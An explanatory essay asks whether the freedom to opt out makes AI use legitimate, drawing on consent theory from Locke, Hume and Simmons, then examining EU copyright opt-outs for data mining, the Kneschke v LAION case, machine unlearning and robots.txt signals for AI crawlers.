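# Does being able to opt out make the use of AI legitimate?

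## How the freedom to refuse is supposed to justify an arrangement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer web searches, draft documents, rank job applications and learn from the text and pictures that people put online. When critics object, the companies, employers and governments that run these systems often reply that nobody has to use them. They argue that a person who dislikes an AI feature can switch it off, close the account, withhold their work or look for another provider, so those who stay have accepted what they get. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over an earlier version of this argument, that people who are free to leave a country agree to its government by staying. Most of the ideas for judging the AI version come from that dispute.

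"Nobody has to use it" can refer to three different refusals. People may refuse to supply data, such as their photographs or novels, for training a model. They may refuse to use a service, such as a chatbot. Or they may refuse to be judged by AI, as when a bank feeds a loan application into scoring software. A defence that works for one of these may be irrelevant to the others. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have written pages that a developer used to train it, and an employer may use software to rank job applicants who never use it themselves.

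Each kind of refusal can operate under an opt-in rule, where something happens to a person only if they agree to it, or an opt-out rule, where it happens unless they object. The form on the screen may look the same under both rules, but the default, meaning the setting that applies when nobody chooses, is different. The default matters because many people never choose, whether because they miss the notice, put it off or cannot find the page. An opt-out rule includes all of them, so anyone who defends it by pointing to the freedom to refuse is treating their silence as some form of agreement.

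Researchers who work with human subjects hold themselves to a stricter standard, informed consent. Odia Kane starts from that standard in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* (2026), an essay for the research institute Data & Society. Participants learn a study's aims, procedures and risks and how the researchers will protect their data, and in nearly all studies they may withdraw at any time. Outside research, people who want to limit data collection can usually either switch off certain settings or stop using the technology altogether, and Kane regards both as false choices. A person may turn off location tracking on a social network while a ride-hailing app keeps it on, and a firm can combine sources to fill the gap, so a setting can work as designed without giving the person what they wanted. People who give up their smartphones lose contact with their community.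 Kane gives examples but no figures, so how often refusals fail in these ways remains open.

### Benefit and entitlement

Defenders of an AI system usually add that it is useful, which may be true but does not show that its use is legitimate. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) distinguished between justifying a state and showing that it is legitimate. To justify a kind of state is to show that having it is a good thing, against the anarchist who thinks people would do better without one. A state is legitimate if it holds a right over particular people, which Simmons describes as an exclusive right to impose binding duties on them, to have them comply and to use coercion if they do not. More generally, legitimacy is the standing that makes it right for someone to exercise power over others, and a person can have power, or use it well, without that standing.

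He compares a state to a business. A firm can be efficient and generous, and treat its willing clients impeccably, without acquiring any right to have you as a client, because you are free to turn down a good bargain. Only some dealing between the two of you could create that right, so legitimacy has to be established separately for each person. On this account, a state may be legitimate with respect to the subjects who have agreed to its rule and illegitimate with respect to their neighbours who have not. By the same reasoning, having ten million contented users doesn't give a software company any rights over someone who declined.

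Unlike a state, a software company cannot imprison anyone, and much of what it does to people involves no command. But the narrower point that merit and entitlement vary independently still applies, so evidence of merit, such as hours saved or satisfied users, is not evidence of entitlement.

Not everyone accepts the separation. Kant, as Simmons reconstructs him, held that nobody can have secure rights outside a state, so each person has a duty to enter one and to obey the laws of their own. Simmons objects that Kant never explains why my refusal to join injures people who already have the security they want. Even if Kant is right, his argument applies only to institutions that people's rights depend on. That case can be made for courts, but it is hard to make for a tool that summarises email. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe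 it is. Simmons replies that rulers could then manufacture their legitimacy by indoctrination, and that people often come to believe in the rights of whoever holds irresistible power over them. The same caution applies to surveys that find the public comfortable with some AI product.

### Locke and Hume on staying

If neither merit nor popularity confers the right, agreement is the obvious candidate. John Locke (1689), in the *Second Treatise of Government*, held that only a person's own consent can place them under any earthly power. But most people never explicitly consent to a government. Locke's answer, in sections 119 to 122, was tacit consent, which is inferred from silence, from staying or from using something. Anyone who has possessions in a government's territory, or enjoys any part of it, thereby consents, whether they hold land for ever, take lodgings for a week or merely travel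 along the highway, so in effect everyone present in the territory consents.

Locke argued that the founders of a commonwealth joined their land to it along with themselves, so anyone who later inherits, buys or uses that land must also submit to the government. But the government has authority over such a person only through the land, so the obligation begins and ends with their enjoyment of it. An owner who has consented only tacitly may sell the land and join another commonwealth, or help to found one in some empty place. Tacit consent does not make anyone a member of the society, just as lodging with a family does not make the lodger a subject of the head of the household. Only an express promise does that, and Locke thought that such a promise normally binds for life.

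Locke used the freedom to leave for a modest purpose, to mark the end of a limited duty. People who say "they could have left" usually want it to justify much more. On Locke's terms, a user who closes an account would owe the company nothing from that day, but a company that has trained a model on the user's writing still has the model.

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume denied that most people consent to their government by staying in the country. Staying can express consent, he wrote, only where a person imagines that the matter depends on their choice. Most people grow up under a government and believe that birth alone settles whom they must obey, so they would deny having made any such choice. Hume also argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages is not free to leave. He compared treating the peasant's staying as consent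 to saying that a man on a ship consents to the master's rule by remaining aboard, though others carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he jumped off.

Hume also imagined a prince who forbids emigration to keep the country from emptying. If allegiance rested on the freedom to leave, the ban would end every subject's allegiance. Hume expected his readers to find that absurd and concluded that government must have some other foundation as well.

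Hume still called consent the best and most sacred foundation of government where it exists. He thought the nearest thing to tacit consent was a foreigner settling in a country whose prince and laws they already knew. The settler could have stayed home. Someone who compares several chatbots and picks one is close to this settler. Someone who opens the word processor they have used for ten years and finds an AI assistant installed in it is closer to the man carried onto the ship asleep, though refusing seldom has such severe consequences.

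### When silence counts as agreement

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agreed with Hume that few people have tacitly consented to their governments, but he thought that in the right setting silence can be genuine consent, as binding as a spoken yes. On his definition, to consent is to give someone else a special right to act in an area where only you are normally free to act. In his example, the chairman of a board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, says that attendance is mandatory, and asks for objections. By staying silent, the members give the chairman a right he did not have before, and they must attend on Tuesday.

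Five conditions must hold before silence of this kind counts:

1. The members know that the moment calls for their agreement or refusal. A member who is asleep, or who did not hear, has agreed to nothing.
2. They have a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and they know how to do it. A chairman who asks the question on his way out of the door has not given them one.
3. They know when that period ends. A member who believes that objections remain open until Friday has not agreed by saying nothing on Monday.
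4. Objecting is reasonable and reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose traditions allow dissent only by way of a perfect back handspring.
5. Objecting does not bring extremely harmful consequences. The condition fails if the chairman is also the local magistrate and jails whoever objects.

Some procedures breach both of the last two conditions. Simmons mentions a chairman who recognises an objection only from members who cut off an arm, and another who requires objectors to resign and forfeit their company benefits. Consent remains intact, however, when a member is merely nervous about speaking to the chairman or afraid of not being offered a lift to the station. Simmons admits that nobody can draw a clear line in the wide range between these extremes. Many disputes about opt-out forms fall in that range, such as those over a form that takes eleven clicks or a refusal that means losing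 a convenient feature.

Locke's traveller on the highway fails nearly all of these conditions. Simmons argues that Locke confused signs of consent with acts that have a similar moral effect for other reasons. People who join a game of baseball may have to accept the umpire's rulings although they never agreed to, because they are taking advantage of an established scheme. Their obligation rests on fairness or gratitude rather than consent. This distinction helps when a company argues that people who have enjoyed a free service for years can hardly object to its using their data. The company may be right, but it then has to show that the exchange is fair, and users' silence is not evidence of that.

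In *Unintentional Consent*, Terence Rajivan Edward disputes that consent requires awareness. In his version of the boardroom, one member daydreams through a clear announcement. It would be quite ordinary for colleagues to tell the daydreamer afterwards that silence was consent and that attendance is now compulsory. Edward suggests that consent depends on whether people are responsible for the sign they gave, and the daydreamer is responsible because they could have listened. If he is right, people who ignore a notification might still be bound by it.

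However, the example is persuasive largely because it is set in a boardroom. Board members have joined a body in which silence after a clear question counts as consent, whereas a person who receives a policy update among forty other emails has committed to much less. Edward also leaves room for the view that unintentional consent cannot create the gravest obligations, such as obedience to a government, which suggests that how far a missed notice can bind someone depends on the stakes. Matej Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to rehabilitate tacit consent in politics by treating it as the absence of active dissent instead of deriving it from residence. This account would suit opt-out schemes, provided that people can in fact dissent, since silence is very weak evidence of consent where nobody can protest.

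In Simmons's boardroom, if someone objects, the chairman has no right to move the meeting and it stays on Thursday, so Simmons had no need to ask what happens after an objection. With AI the answer is often unclear. Suppose the chairman invites objections, allows plenty of time, writes each one down and holds the meeting on Tuesday anyway. All five conditions are met, but the objections have changed nothing. So for any opt-out, one has to ask whether refusing stops the use. It may not when a person declines to give a company a photograph that a friend has already uploaded, or withdraws an essay after a developer has finished training on it.

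It also matters whether everyone affected can refuse. On Simmons's definition, consent gives others permission to act only within the consenter's own area of freedom. The board's silence therefore binds only the board, not the caretaker who must now unlock the building early on a Tuesday. Locke similarly argued that a father's promise cannot bind his son. AI systems affect many people who never chose to use them. When one participant in a video call switches on automatic transcription, for example, the software records everybody.

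### Acceptable alternatives

Simmons's fifth condition excludes only extreme penalties, so it still allows a great deal of ordinary pressure. The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers a test that applies to such pressure. In *The free market, force and choice* (2009), she criticises Robert Nozick's libertarian defence of the market for defining both freedom and voluntariness by reference to rights, and argues that the two are distinct. On her account, people are free to do something if nothing prevents them, and they do it voluntarily unless they do it because they have no acceptable alternative.

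Ben Colburn's *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008) retells Serena Olsaretti's two examples. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave because nobody would stop her, but she stays because she would die on the journey, so her staying is not voluntary. Wendy lives behind a fence she cannot cross, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is content there.

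Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard, which Olsaretti ties to well-being. A guest who finds only champagne tolerable cannot claim that he had no acceptable alternative to it. Voluntariness also depends on the person's reason for choosing. If an employer requires its staff to use AI, a worker who complies only because she cannot survive without the wage does so non-voluntarily, while a colleague who would have used the tool anyway acts voluntarily. So neither the rule alone nor the number of people who comply shows whether a particular person complies voluntarily.

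Whether a choice is voluntary depends on the chooser's reasons, and therefore also on what the chooser knows. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty. She could safely have refused, but because she did not know that, her act was non-voluntary. Likewise, an opt-out that people have never heard of does not make their use of AI voluntary. Colburn would also narrow the test, so that an option counts as unacceptable only if it brings serious harm to the chooser or to people whose well-being the chooser takes as their own. Otherwise, a strong swimmer who saves a drowning baby because she believes she morally must would act non-voluntarily. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*, accepts the point about information but wants the moral character of the options to count as well. Their disagreement would matter in judging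 whether a nurse acts voluntarily when she uses software she distrusts because her patients would otherwise wait longer.

In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, the libertarian writer Anthony de Jasay complains that Olsaretti treats a gunman's victim and a worker with no other job available as alike, which implies that people can be forced without anyone forcing them. The complaint has some merit, since people can lack good options through nobody's fault, and it would be odd to blame one employer for the whole labour market. But we can call a choice non-voluntary without blaming anyone. Doing so rules out only the defence that “they chose it”. The complaint is also weaker when the party offering the choice has itself made the alternative worse, as when American schools must accept AI in Google Search or lose the search engine.

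Hume's peasant lacks what economists who study bargaining call an outside option, which is whatever a party is left with if it refuses the deal. The better the outside option, the more real the refusal. An outside option can get worse even if the terms of the offer stay the same. An opt-out clause may stay in a contract for years while competing providers close or adopt the same practice, so that refusing, which was easy at first, becomes ruinous.

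### Exit and voice

The usual terms for how dissatisfied people respond come from the economist Albert Hirschman. People can exit, which means leaving or refusing an arrangement they object to, or they can use voice, which is, in Hirschman's words, “any attempt at all to change” the situation instead of escaping it, whether by complaint, vote, bargaining or protest. Susan Helper, who applied these terms to firms and their suppliers, traces them to his reflections on the declining service of the Nigerian state railway.

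Economists tend to trust exit. Milton Friedman argued for school vouchers because they would let parents express their views directly, by moving their children to another school, instead of relying mostly on "cumbrous political channels". According to Washington Monthly, Hirschman called this a near perfect example of economists' bias and observed that the direct way to express a view is to express it.

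Hirschman warned that when quality falls, the people who care about it most tend to leave first, and they are often the ones whose complaints would have been most effective. The Nigerian railway lost its most demanding customers to road transport, and its managers had little reason to mind because public money covered the losses. An easy way out can therefore leave a provider with fewer critics. A subscriber who knows enough to find a hidden setting and turn off faulty AI summaries no longer sees them and stops writing in about them. This effect is not inevitable, because a company also has more reason to listen to a customer who could leave.

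In a later essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman conceded that he had biased the comparison in favour of exit by assuming that it generally requires no sacrifice, except where loyalty is involved, while voice takes time and effort. He now thought he had underrated voice, which people sometimes find rewarding in itself. His assumption about exit also fits AI badly, since refusing AI often requires some sacrifice and doesn't solve the problem for some people. Kane mentions ride-hailing drivers in California who have begun to organise against self-driving cars. A driver who never rides in one may still lose fares to them, so the drivers can address their objection only through voice.

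### What exit is good for without consent

A lifeboat would make Hume's passenger better off, even if it did not make him a volunteer. Being able to leave limits harm because people can end their exposure sooner, without first proving to anyone that the harm is real. It also limits power. A provider has little hold over customers who can leave without losing anything, and the less power it has, the less there is to legitimate. A café, for example, is not asked to justify its right to serve weak coffee, because its customers can easily go elsewhere.

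Customers who leave also put pressure on providers, without having to agree among themselves or persuade a regulator. The risk of losing them can protect customers who would never think of leaving, as long as the provider cannot tell the two groups apart and has no treasury to cover its losses.

The freedom to refuse also lets people live differently without first winning an argument. Voice often works through majorities, and people with unusual convictions may lose every vote. Simmons insists that merely declining to take part in an enterprise is not an attack on it, and that an enterprise has no right to force the unwilling even if it cannot survive without them. Kane describes people who carry “analog bags” of offline activities or hold phone-free gatherings, which they can do without anyone's permission. Locke wrote that people had always withdrawn from the governments of their birth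 and set up small commonwealths elsewhere, which multiplied “as long as there was room enough”, until the stronger swallowed the weaker. Someone who wants to work or search the web without AI similarly needs employers and companies that still offer that option.

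## Copyright in the European Union: works may be mined unless the owner objects

Copyright normally works by opt-in. Nobody may copy an illustrator's drawing without permission, and an illustrator who ignores a request has in effect refused it. In 2019 the European Union reversed this default for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may now copy a work to mine it unless the owner has objected. AI developers rely on this rule when they train models on books, photographs and web pages they have not licensed.

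### How the exception works

A developer has to download works before training a model on them, and each download makes a copy, which copyright restricts. Article 4 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market lets developers make these copies without permission if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved the right to mine them. They may then keep the copies for as long as the mining requires, and do not have to notify or pay the owner.

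Lawful access is usually easy to show. In 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court accepted that it covers any picture freely available on the web, even a watermarked preview that an agency displays to sell the original. But according to *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, a Munich court found that the music generator Suno had no lawful access to songs it had scraped from YouTube by circumventing download restrictions.

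Lawyers call the owner's objection a rights reservation. Under Article 4(3) the owner must make it expressly and in an appropriate manner, for example in machine-readable form if the work is online. If the reservation is valid, the developer needs a licence to mine the work. Article 3 contains a separate exception for research organisations such as universities, and owners cannot opt out of that exception.

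Article 4 limits the owner's right, much as the exception for quotation does, so anyone who relies on it needs no permission and the owner's silence is not treated as consent. If that were the whole defence, Simmons's conditions would be irrelevant. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, also appeals to the owner's freedom to refuse. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), a reply to a Parliament that had found the present rules insufficient, calls effective means of reserving rights a crucial element of the balance behind Article 4. So even on the Commission's account, much of the defence depends on whether owners can object and whether objecting works.

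### What model providers must do

The directive leaves owners to enforce their reservations themselves. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds a duty that a public authority can enforce. Under Article 53(1)(c), a company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must identify and respect rights reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies and has had enforcement powers since August 2026.

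The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet the duty. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission has approved the code as adequate, as the technology lawyers' association SCL explains in *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls when collecting material from the web, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give owners a contact for complaints.

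To respect owners' reservations, signatories commit to using crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator lists what crawlers should leave alone. They also commit to respecting other appropriate machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted or an EU-level process has identified. A company that doesn't sign still has the duty under Article 53 and must find its own way to meet it.

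### Kneschke v LAION

The leading German case on reservations concerns one photograph. Robert Kneschke, a Berlin-based stock photographer according to heise online's *AI Training*, offered his pictures through an agency that showed previews on its website. The agency's terms forbade visitors from accessing the site with "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". In the second half of 2021, LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, downloaded one of the previews anyway.

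CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), an English version of a court press release, describes how LAION built a dataset for training image generators. LAION took the web addresses and captions of images from an existing American dataset, downloaded each image, and used software to check whether the caption matched the picture. It discarded the poor matches and recorded the address and caption of the rest. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B, has 5.85 billion entries and is free for anyone to use. It contains links to the pictures but not the pictures themselves.

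Kneschke asked for an injunction, and on 27 September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim. The judges held that LAION could use the research exception because assembling a dataset is a step towards later knowledge and LAION released the dataset for free. That decided the case, but they also doubted whether LAION could have relied on the German version of Article 4. They thought Kneschke could invoke his agency's reservation, and they were inclined to treat a reservation in ordinary words as machine-readable if software can understand it. They reasoned that it would be inconsistent to let developers build ever better text-reading models under the Article 4 exception without requiring them to use such models to read an objection.

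Kneschke appealed and lost again on 10 December 2025. The appeal court agreed that the research exception applied and that the agency's reservation counted as the photographer's own. But according to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), it held that the reservation was not in the machine-readable form that German law requires, so the general mining exception also protected LAION.

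Under the appeal court's test, a machine must be able to interpret the words of an owner's objection, not just capture them, so that an automated process leaves the reserved work alone. The court applied this test to the technology of late 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that software could then interpret a sentence in a website's terms in this way. Paul Keller, in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*, doubts that a court would reach the same result for a download made in 2025, when language models could extract the meaning of such a sentence. The ruling therefore settles little about what an owner should write today.

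Courts elsewhere have disagreed on this point. Keller contrasts a 2024 Amsterdam decision that required a reservation automated systems can detect and process in practice with a Danish ruling of October 2025 that accepted a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy. Neither dispute was about AI training. Still, a picture agency that used the same terms across the EU could have had its objection accepted in Copenhagen and rejected in Hamburg.

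The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. According to *Datensatz für KI-Training* (AFP, 2026), the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and left open whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not mining, since mining means evaluating large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of mining. Koch pointed out that his court must refer unresolved questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, and *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) described the German court as poised to do so.

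The court has not yet ruled. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), a news report from late November, gives 17 December as the decision date. A referral to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg would delay the final answer further. That court may not settle the matter sooner through another case either, because its Advocate General has advised it not to answer the questions about training in a dispute between a Hungarian publisher and Google (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*, 2026).

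Most of the attention has gone to the argument over reservations written in plain words, but under the Hamburg judgments Kneschke would have lost even if his reservation had been perfectly coded. Owners cannot opt out of the research exception, and the appeal judges applied it even though commercial developers can use LAION's dataset. A reservation becomes relevant again when such a developer follows the links and downloads the pictures, because the developer is then making its own copies.

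### No agreed way to object

The Commission has been trying to draw up an official list of accepted signals, which would spare owners much of this uncertainty. According to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*, officials invited comments from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. The law firm CMS says the next step is for the interested parties to discuss the issue and try to reach general agreement on a standardised list.

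The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, an article from a technology-industry lobby, reports that the first workshop in June 2026 ended in disagreement on all sides and that the Commission delayed the second. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission by the non-profit behind the well-known free licences, still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the problems, along with disregard for existing tools such as robots.txt. The Commission has not yet published its list.

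Part of the difficulty is technical. Some signals, such as robots.txt and a publishers' protocol called TDMRep, apply only to a particular web address, so they don't cover copies elsewhere. Other signals are embedded in the picture file, so in principle they travel with it. The Disruptive Competition Project objects that anyone can alter embedded data and that web platforms routinely strip it when they compress images. It also warns that instructions can conflict, as when a site's TDMRep setting forbids mining but its robots.txt allows OpenAI's crawler. It recommends robots.txt over the alternatives, with improvements by the internet's standards bodies.

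These objections come from an interested party, but they are plausible, and they weaken the case for an opt-out rule as much as the case for any particular protocol. If robots.txt is the only signal that works at scale, an illustrator can object only on websites whose settings they control. A drawing on a client's website or a fan's blog can then be mined against the illustrator's wishes.

A registry might close this gap. *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, summarises a feasibility study that the Commission funded. The study favours an EU register of reservations based on digital fingerprints, which are codes that software computes from the content of a work. The fingerprint stays the same in renamed files, other formats and near-identical copies, so a developer could check a picture against the register wherever the crawler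 had found it. The register is still only a proposal, and it would not decide who owns a work, so it is unclear what would happen if two people registered the same drawing or someone registered another person's.

### Who should have to ask

Under an opt-in rule, asking permission for the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B would take about 97 million hours, assuming one minute to find each owner and send a request. That is a year's full-time work for some 54,000 people, before anybody had replied. Many owners would be impossible to trace. An association that gives its data away could never pay for this, and a small company could hardly do so either, but the largest developers could at least buy access to the biggest archives. An opt-in rule might therefore mean that only the companies critics of AI like least could develop it.

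Researchers and small language communities could also lose. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that countries with restrictive rules give up the chance to develop models that understand their own culture and language. He prefers the European opt-out to a duty to license every item, though he believes an unrestricted exception would add more to economic output. He also points out that copyright still protects owners against infringing output from a finished model, so they can defend their interests after training as well. He acknowledges that easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners.

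Developers do not always have to approach owners one by one, which weakens the cost argument. Musicians have long authorised collecting societies, such as Germany's GEMA, to license their work in bulk, and the Commission is considering measures to make such licences easier for AI. Bulk licensing would help less with pictures on the web, because many of their owners have never joined such a society.

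An opt-out rule also shifts the burden from developers to owners. Every owner who cares must learn that the exception exists, find out which signal counts, and apply it everywhere the work appears. Under an opt-in rule, only the developers who want a work have to do anything, and they know what they are collecting and expect to gain from it. The objection about copies on other people's sites is more serious, because even a diligent owner cannot solve that problem.

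Much of the disagreement is about whether owners who have not objected would mind if someone asked them. If most would not mind, an opt-in rule gives up a great deal of useful research to protect a few. If most would refuse or ask for payment, an opt-out rule permits mining they would not have allowed for free. The number of reservations cannot settle this, because owners who have never heard of the rule and owners who are content with it both file none.

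The United Kingdom came close to adopting the European model but has shelved the plan. In December 2024 its government consulted on an exception for mining with a right to opt out, which it favoured at the time. Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, reports that respondents said opting out would be a heavy burden on individual creators and small firms, and impossible to manage across many platforms and copies. The government also worried that existing tools were not standardised, accessible or granular. It is gathering more evidence and will not change copyright law until it is confident that a reform would work, so British law still has no general exception for commercial mining.

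In practice this stricter default protects British owners less than it may seem. The Freelance notes that when the picture agency Getty sued the developer Stability AI in London, its claim failed in part because the court could not rule on copying done abroad. The AI Act is designed to limit this way of avoiding copyright law by requiring any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a copyright policy.

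### Objecting after the model exists

Both rules work best before anyone has copied the work. If an owner objects later, LAION can delete the row from its table and a developer can delete the stored picture, but neither step changes a model that the developer has already trained. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters slightly with each batch of examples. No particular parameter holds one illustrator's drawings, so the developer cannot erase them by deleting particular parameters.

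The sure way to remove a work's influence is to train the model again without it. Meta reported that the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours of processor time to train. No developer will repeat that for one illustrator, although it can leave the work out of its next model. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, proposes a method that needs less computation. The developer splits the training data into portions and trains a separate component on each, so removing a work requires retraining only one component. But the developer has to plan for this from the start, and the components may perform worse together than a single model trained on everything.

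Other researchers have tried to remove selected material from finished models, with fragile results. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested language models after treatments meant to remove some knowledge while preserving general ability. On average the models retained 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a common way to make a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. Even a perfect treatment would work only on copies the developer still controls. In 2022 Stability AI published the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator it had trained on pictures from LAION-5B, and it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

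European law doesn't clearly oblige developers to attempt any of this. The Hamburg appeal court assessed the reservation as it stood when LAION downloaded the picture. On that approach, an owner who objects a year later has no claim over the earlier copy.

In November 2025 a Munich court opened another route for copyright owners when it ruled on song lyrics that OpenAI's models could reproduce. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judges saw the memorised lyrics as a copy that remains in the trained model and serves no further mining, so the exception did not cover them. The headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's legal database, go further and apply the exception to copying while assembling training data but not to copying during training itself. An appeal is pending. If the ruling stands, the owner of a memorised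 work could take action over a finished model even if they had never reserved their rights. That would help the writers of famous lyrics, which models tend to memorise because they occur so often in the data, but most illustrators could not show that a model has memorised their work.

### What an illustrator's silence amounts to

Suppose an illustrator who works alone has a small portfolio website, sells some pictures through an agency, posts sketches on a social network, and draws for magazines that publish the drawings on their own websites. The illustrator has never reserved any rights, and a developer's crawler has collected all of these pictures.

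The chairman in Simmons's boardroom asks the members a question and waits, but nobody asked the illustrator. Notice came through a directive and then national laws, which few people outside publishing and technology had reason to read. The AI Act gives owners some information afterwards by requiring providers to publish a summary of their training data, including the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Smaller providers need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Such a list will probably include the social network but not the portfolio site. The Commission recommends that providers answer owners who ask about a particular site, but providers are free to ignore these requests.

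Simmons also requires a reasonable period for objections, with a known end. Article 4 sets no period. The illustrator may object at any time, but the objection applies only to copies made afterwards, and a crawler may copy a drawing the night it goes online. In effect, the period ends at a moment the illustrator cannot know. Germany's exception took effect in June 2021, so Kneschke's agency had at most a few months to put its wording into the right form before LAION's download.

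Objecting is reasonably easy on the portfolio site, where one file may be enough. Elsewhere the illustrator depends on the agency, the social network, each magazine and strangers who have reposted the drawings to set the signal. The illustrator must also choose a form of words or code while courts and officials disagree about which forms count. Unlike the members of Simmons's imaginary board, who know they can dissent only by performing a perfect back handspring, the illustrator may not know what counts as an objection.

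The illustrator faces no severe penalty for objecting, since a reservation against mining does not in itself cost them any income. Edward's point about the daydreaming board member, extended to professionals who ought to know the law of their trade, has some force against a newspaper group that employs lawyers and web engineers, runs its own site and has followed the dispute for years. Such a company has had notice and can write a reservation this afternoon, so if it chooses not to, its silence about future copying is close to real agreement. The illustrator's silence is mostly evidence that they did not know they could object or could not reach the copies. A developer who mines both has to defend its use of the drawings on the ground that the legislature allowed it, and cannot add that the illustrator could have said no.

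## robots.txt: how websites refuse AI crawlers, who sets the refusal and whether it is obeyed

Most website owners who refuse AI training do so in robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site that crawlers should read before they fetch anything else. The convention dates from 1994 and was first meant to keep crawlers from overloading servers. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that by July 2025, 94% of 12 million websites had a robots.txt file with at least one instruction. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI models promise to obey robots.txt.

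### Asking a crawler to stay away

Suppose an online magazine wants to appear in ChatGPT's search results but does not want OpenAI to train models on its articles. Its file could look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

A crawler that follows the convention requests this file, looks for its own name after "User-agent" and applies the lines beneath. GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, should not fetch any articles, because the slash after "Disallow" stands for the whole site. OAI-SearchBot, which gathers pages for ChatGPT's search, may fetch everything. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file does not name, and those crawlers should stay out of the drafts folder. A crawler that finds its own name ignores the asterisk group, so this magazine has also opened its drafts to OAI-SearchBot,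 probably by accident.

OpenAI has a third program, ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) likewise sorts AI crawlers into those that collect training data, those that build search indexes and those that fetch pages for an assistant. The last two serve retrieval, in which a finished model draws on a page to answer a question. A site owner may well want to allow only training or only retrieval, and can do so if the company uses a separate crawler name for each. Google's main crawler serves both its search results and its AI answers, so owners can't use this method to refuse one and allow the other.

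The owner also has to know the crawlers' names. Liu and colleagues listed 24 for AI alone, and for several of them they could find no documentation from the company. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), an article on contract law, points out that an owner can keep out an unfamiliar crawler only by refusing all crawlers, including those of the search engines that bring readers.

In September 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites, proposed a way to refuse uses instead of names. Its Content Signals add one line to the file:

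```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-input=no, ai-train=no
```

In Cloudflare's definitions, "search" means building a search index, "ai-input" means feeding the page to a model for an immediate answer, and "ai-train" means training or fine-tuning a model. Because these signals name uses rather than crawlers, one line can address a crawler the owner has never heard of. Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare gives creators new tool to control use of their content* explains that "no" refuses a use, while leaving a signal out expresses no preference. An owner who writes nothing about training has therefore neither agreed nor objected, but the EU's mining exception allows the mining unless the owner objects.

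Few publishers have adopted Content-Signal, a robots.txt line about how a site's content may be used. *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a count by the news industry standards body IPTC, finds it on 21 of 502 news sites. At its launch, Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews* doubted whether Google would comply. Dobler's *Google* (2026) reports Google's position that robots.txt governs access to pages, not what AI does with them. On that view, Google does not have to follow a line about uses.

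### Requests and blocks

A robots.txt file can list pages that a website asks crawlers not to fetch, but it cannot stop a program from fetching them. The Robots Exclusion Protocol, which made the convention a formal standard in 2022, says that its rules are not a form of access authorisation.

A website owner can also actively block crawlers. The web server, or a service such as Cloudflare that sits between the server and its visitors, checks each request and answers unwelcome ones with an error message, a puzzle or a page of fake text. In *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, a set of slides on the study by Liu and colleagues, Luo estimates that about 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites use active blocking, compared with about 11% that refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt. At least 5.7% of sites using Cloudflare had switched on its "Block AI" setting.

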